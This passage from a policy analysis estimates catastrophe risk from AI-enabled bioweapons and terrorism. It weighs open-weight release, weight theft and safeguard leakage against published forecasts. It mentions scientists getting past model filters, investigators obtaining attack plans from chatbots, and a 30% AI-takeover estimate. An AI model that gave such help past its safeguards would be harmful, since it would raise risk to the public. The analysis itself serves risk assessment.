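Cutting s tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, barely changes the total when an open model follows after six months, because the safeguards apply only to the first half year, which already contributed little. They may still be worth having, since they give defenders six months to prepare, but they can do little about the two and a half years afterwards.

In the theft case, the same improvement halves the total from 0.020 to 0.010 and raises theft's share from 39% to 88%. The share rises mainly because the safeguards have removed most of the other risk. Theft also adds slightly more risk than before, 0.0085 instead of 0.0077, because the stolen weights replace a better protected service. With these inputs, theft makes up more than half of the total once s falls below about 7%.

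So a developer that is far ahead of every open model and already has strong safeguards should probably work next on securing its weights. But when s is 0.5, theft accounts for only 7% of the total, and the developer would do better to fix its safeguards first.

Theft's share also depends on the length of the period. Over ten years, with s at 0.1, no open equivalent and the same theft rate, it would be 66%, because a theft in the second year leaves eight more years of unrestricted use. But the formula assumes that d stays constant, which nobody expects over ten years.

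### Changing the attackers

With other attackers, the status of the weights can matter much less. The first row below is the original example, and the other rows use different invented inputs.

| Group | A × d | s | Open after 6 months | Never open or stolen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| Novices held back by laboratory work | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
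| Trained scientists who get past the filters | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.010 |
| A state with its own model | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |

The model can't do the laboratory work for the novices, so their d is a tenth of its original value and every total falls tenfold. An early release now adds 0.010 catastrophes, less than the 0.012 in the original example with no release or theft. A physical obstacle that cuts d by nine tenths would therefore prevent more catastrophes than keeping the weights closed for all three years.

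Screening orders for synthetic DNA might be such an obstacle. Greenblatt thinks much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that have just begun to help amateurs. He doesn't expect it to be enough once models can help substantially with advanced weapons research.

The survey by Parry and colleagues suggests how much a change in laboratory skill matters. The median respondent put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of people with AI succeeded in a repeat of the novice trial, 0.7% if 25% did (the forecast mentioned earlier), and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie almost on a straight line, and each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk. The formula would produce the same pattern if the number of attempts and the later stages of the attack stayed fixed. At zero success, the line would leave a risk of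 about 0.2%, which would have to come from laboratory accidents and from people who don't need the model.

The scientists in the table make two attempts a year and gain 2 percentage points per attempt. They get 90% of the model's help from the closed service because their requests look like ordinary research. Keeping the weights closed prevents only 0.010 of the 0.118, so for this group the weak safeguards decide the total.

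The state makes one attempt every 20 years. Its specialists would succeed 60% of the time without AI, 62% with the state's own model, and 63% with the leading foreign model. Over three years, the expected number of catastrophes from the state's existing capacity is 0.05 × 0.62 × 3 = 0.093. The foreign model's release adds at most 0.0015. Export controls on its weights would hardly affect this state, although they might matter for a state with few specialists and no good model.

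### How the invented inputs compare with published ones

In Righetti's scenario, described earlier, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. Using this increase of 0.85 percentage points in place of A × d gives 0.022 expected epidemics over three years with a release after six months, and 0.0026 with no release or theft. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with AI. Using their increase of 0.5 percentage points lowers the two results to 0.013 and 0.0015.

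The invented 0.04 a year is therefore about five times Righetti's central estimate and eight times his reviewers'. A reader who wants totals for engineered epidemics can divide the totals in the tables by about five or eight, which leaves the ratios between the columns unchanged.

Greenblatt guesses that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-safeguarded closed models could give that help. Righetti's estimate implies far fewer extra deaths, about 12,000 a year. Most of the gap comes from severity. Greenblatt has in mind pandemics like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, whereas Righetti's central estimate for one epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. Greenblatt puts the added chance of a COVID-like pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance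 of exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.3% or some even deadlier events.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing models at this level probably does more good than harm. Researchers outside the large companies could use the weights to study AI safety, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. He expects both to lower the risk of AI systems taking over, which he put at roughly 30%. He doesn't campaign for such releases, and he expects them to become harmful once models can greatly speed up work on biological weapons. His argument is relevant to deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't lower the misuse estimate. It also depends on his high estimate of takeover risk, and he concedes that open weights would be much less useful if companies gave safety researchers better access.

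### What the forecasting study can and can't separate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

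In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% if governments and companies took two sets of measures together. One set required the most advanced models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests. The other required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

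The 1.5% and 0.4% figures belong to different scenarios, so it would be wrong to say that the measures cut the risk from one to the other. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% can't be attributed to closed weights alone, because the same set of measures includes jailbreak safeguards and the 0.4% also depends on screening.

Some arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. AI added 0.95 percentage points in that scenario, and 0.1 points remained after both sets of measures, or about 11%. If screening alone would have left half of the added risk, closed weights and safeguards must have reduced the rest to 21%. If screening alone would have left a fifth, they need only have reduced the rest to 53%. An analyst could therefore fit a wide range of values of s to the same answer. (Subtracting medians is also a rough method, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next.)

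In the scenario, the law also closes every advanced model, so the scenario corresponds to the column of the table with no open equivalent. It can't predict the effect of a single developer keeping its weights private while others publish theirs.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, well after o3's result, the median forecast was only 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% one might infer from that result, even before respondents learned how the laboratory trial had turned out. The surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions, so their forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. But the gap suggests that the experts of 2025 put too much weight on a written test, or assumed that a model able to pass it would also be better at helping people in a laboratory.

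### The Belfer Center's predictions

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, appeared in October 2026 and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Casper discussed the work in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He defines a major event by the legal threshold described earlier, which just over 50 deaths would meet. That is far fewer than the 100,000 deaths in the forecasting study, so his view that there are credible risks within months or a year or two doesn't conflict with a forecast of 0.3%.

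Casper expects the first very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The example shows why he might name both. If one company offered the capability with an s of 0.8, and nobody released or stole comparable weights, the total would be 0.04 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.096, almost as much as the 0.102 from an early release. The risk could stay that high until someone made the company improve its safeguards.

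The prediction doesn't specify whether an attack is more likely to involve an open model or a poorly safeguarded one, so it can't settle whether release is the decisive step. It is also fairly likely to come true, because these models together make up a large part of what attackers can use. An attack with a closed model that had excellent safeguards would count against it, and an attack with weights stolen from a careful company arguably would too.

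In another forecast, which is easier to check, Casper thought an open model might match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open models have stayed about six months behind. That lag corresponds to the six-month column of the table. If the match came a year later than he expected, the total in the example would fall from 0.102 to 0.066.

Casper says that the best safeguards for closed models are very strong when used together, and that no known attack defeats the combination. The safeguards companies offer can be much weaker, and the strictest filters mostly cover biology. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok,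 including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. This result can't be turned into a value for s, because a plan is not an attack, but it makes an s of 0.01 hard to defend for attacks of this kind.

### The least certain inputs

The total depends most on A and d, the inputs we know least about. Righetti's range for his AI scenario spans a factor of more than 80. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The range narrowed in the follow-up survey, but by then respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some of the narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group.

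Uncertainty about the other inputs changes the total less, at least in the example. Lengthening the release lag from 3 to 24 months reduces the total from 0.111 to 0.048. With no open equivalent, raising the theft rate from 0.0025 to 0.2 a year increases the total from 0.012 to 0.039. The value of s hardly matters after an early release, but with no release or theft, raising s from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the total ten times larger.

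Of these, the release lag is the best measured, at least for hacking, and theft by states is the worst.

A is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what people want and what they believe will work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* makes the argument described earlier, that terrorists prefer simple, reliable technology. It adds that many of the threats people anticipate from AI remain hypothetical. CSIS quotes this article to support a similar view, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

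Terrorists who prefer simple tools still have reason to use AI, because chatbots are cheap and easy to use. Homeland Security News Wire describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its bombs, tactics and security. None of this had reached the scale of a catastrophe. But an analyst who uses Casper's threshold of 50 deaths has to count bombings as well as pandemics, and A is much larger for bombings.

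A can also change suddenly. Greenblatt worries that a few early incidents with heavy news coverage could lead to imitation, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States. If A rose from 100 to 300 a year after the first attack, the risk in every later year of the example would be three times as high.

The ranking of the routes is more certain than the total. For a single group, A × d multiplies every column of the table equally, so release after six months adds far more than a 5% theft rate whether the yearly figure is 0.04 or 0.0004. This does not always hold with several groups, because their values of s differ. Release matters much less if most of the danger comes from scientists who already get past the filters than if it comes from novices.

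None of the ranges covers attacks that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* treats this as the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts can't assign probabilities to events missing from their list. Filters would probably miss such an attack too, since companies build them for known threats. In that case, s would start close to 1 even on a well-protected service and fall only once the company understood the danger and added a filter.
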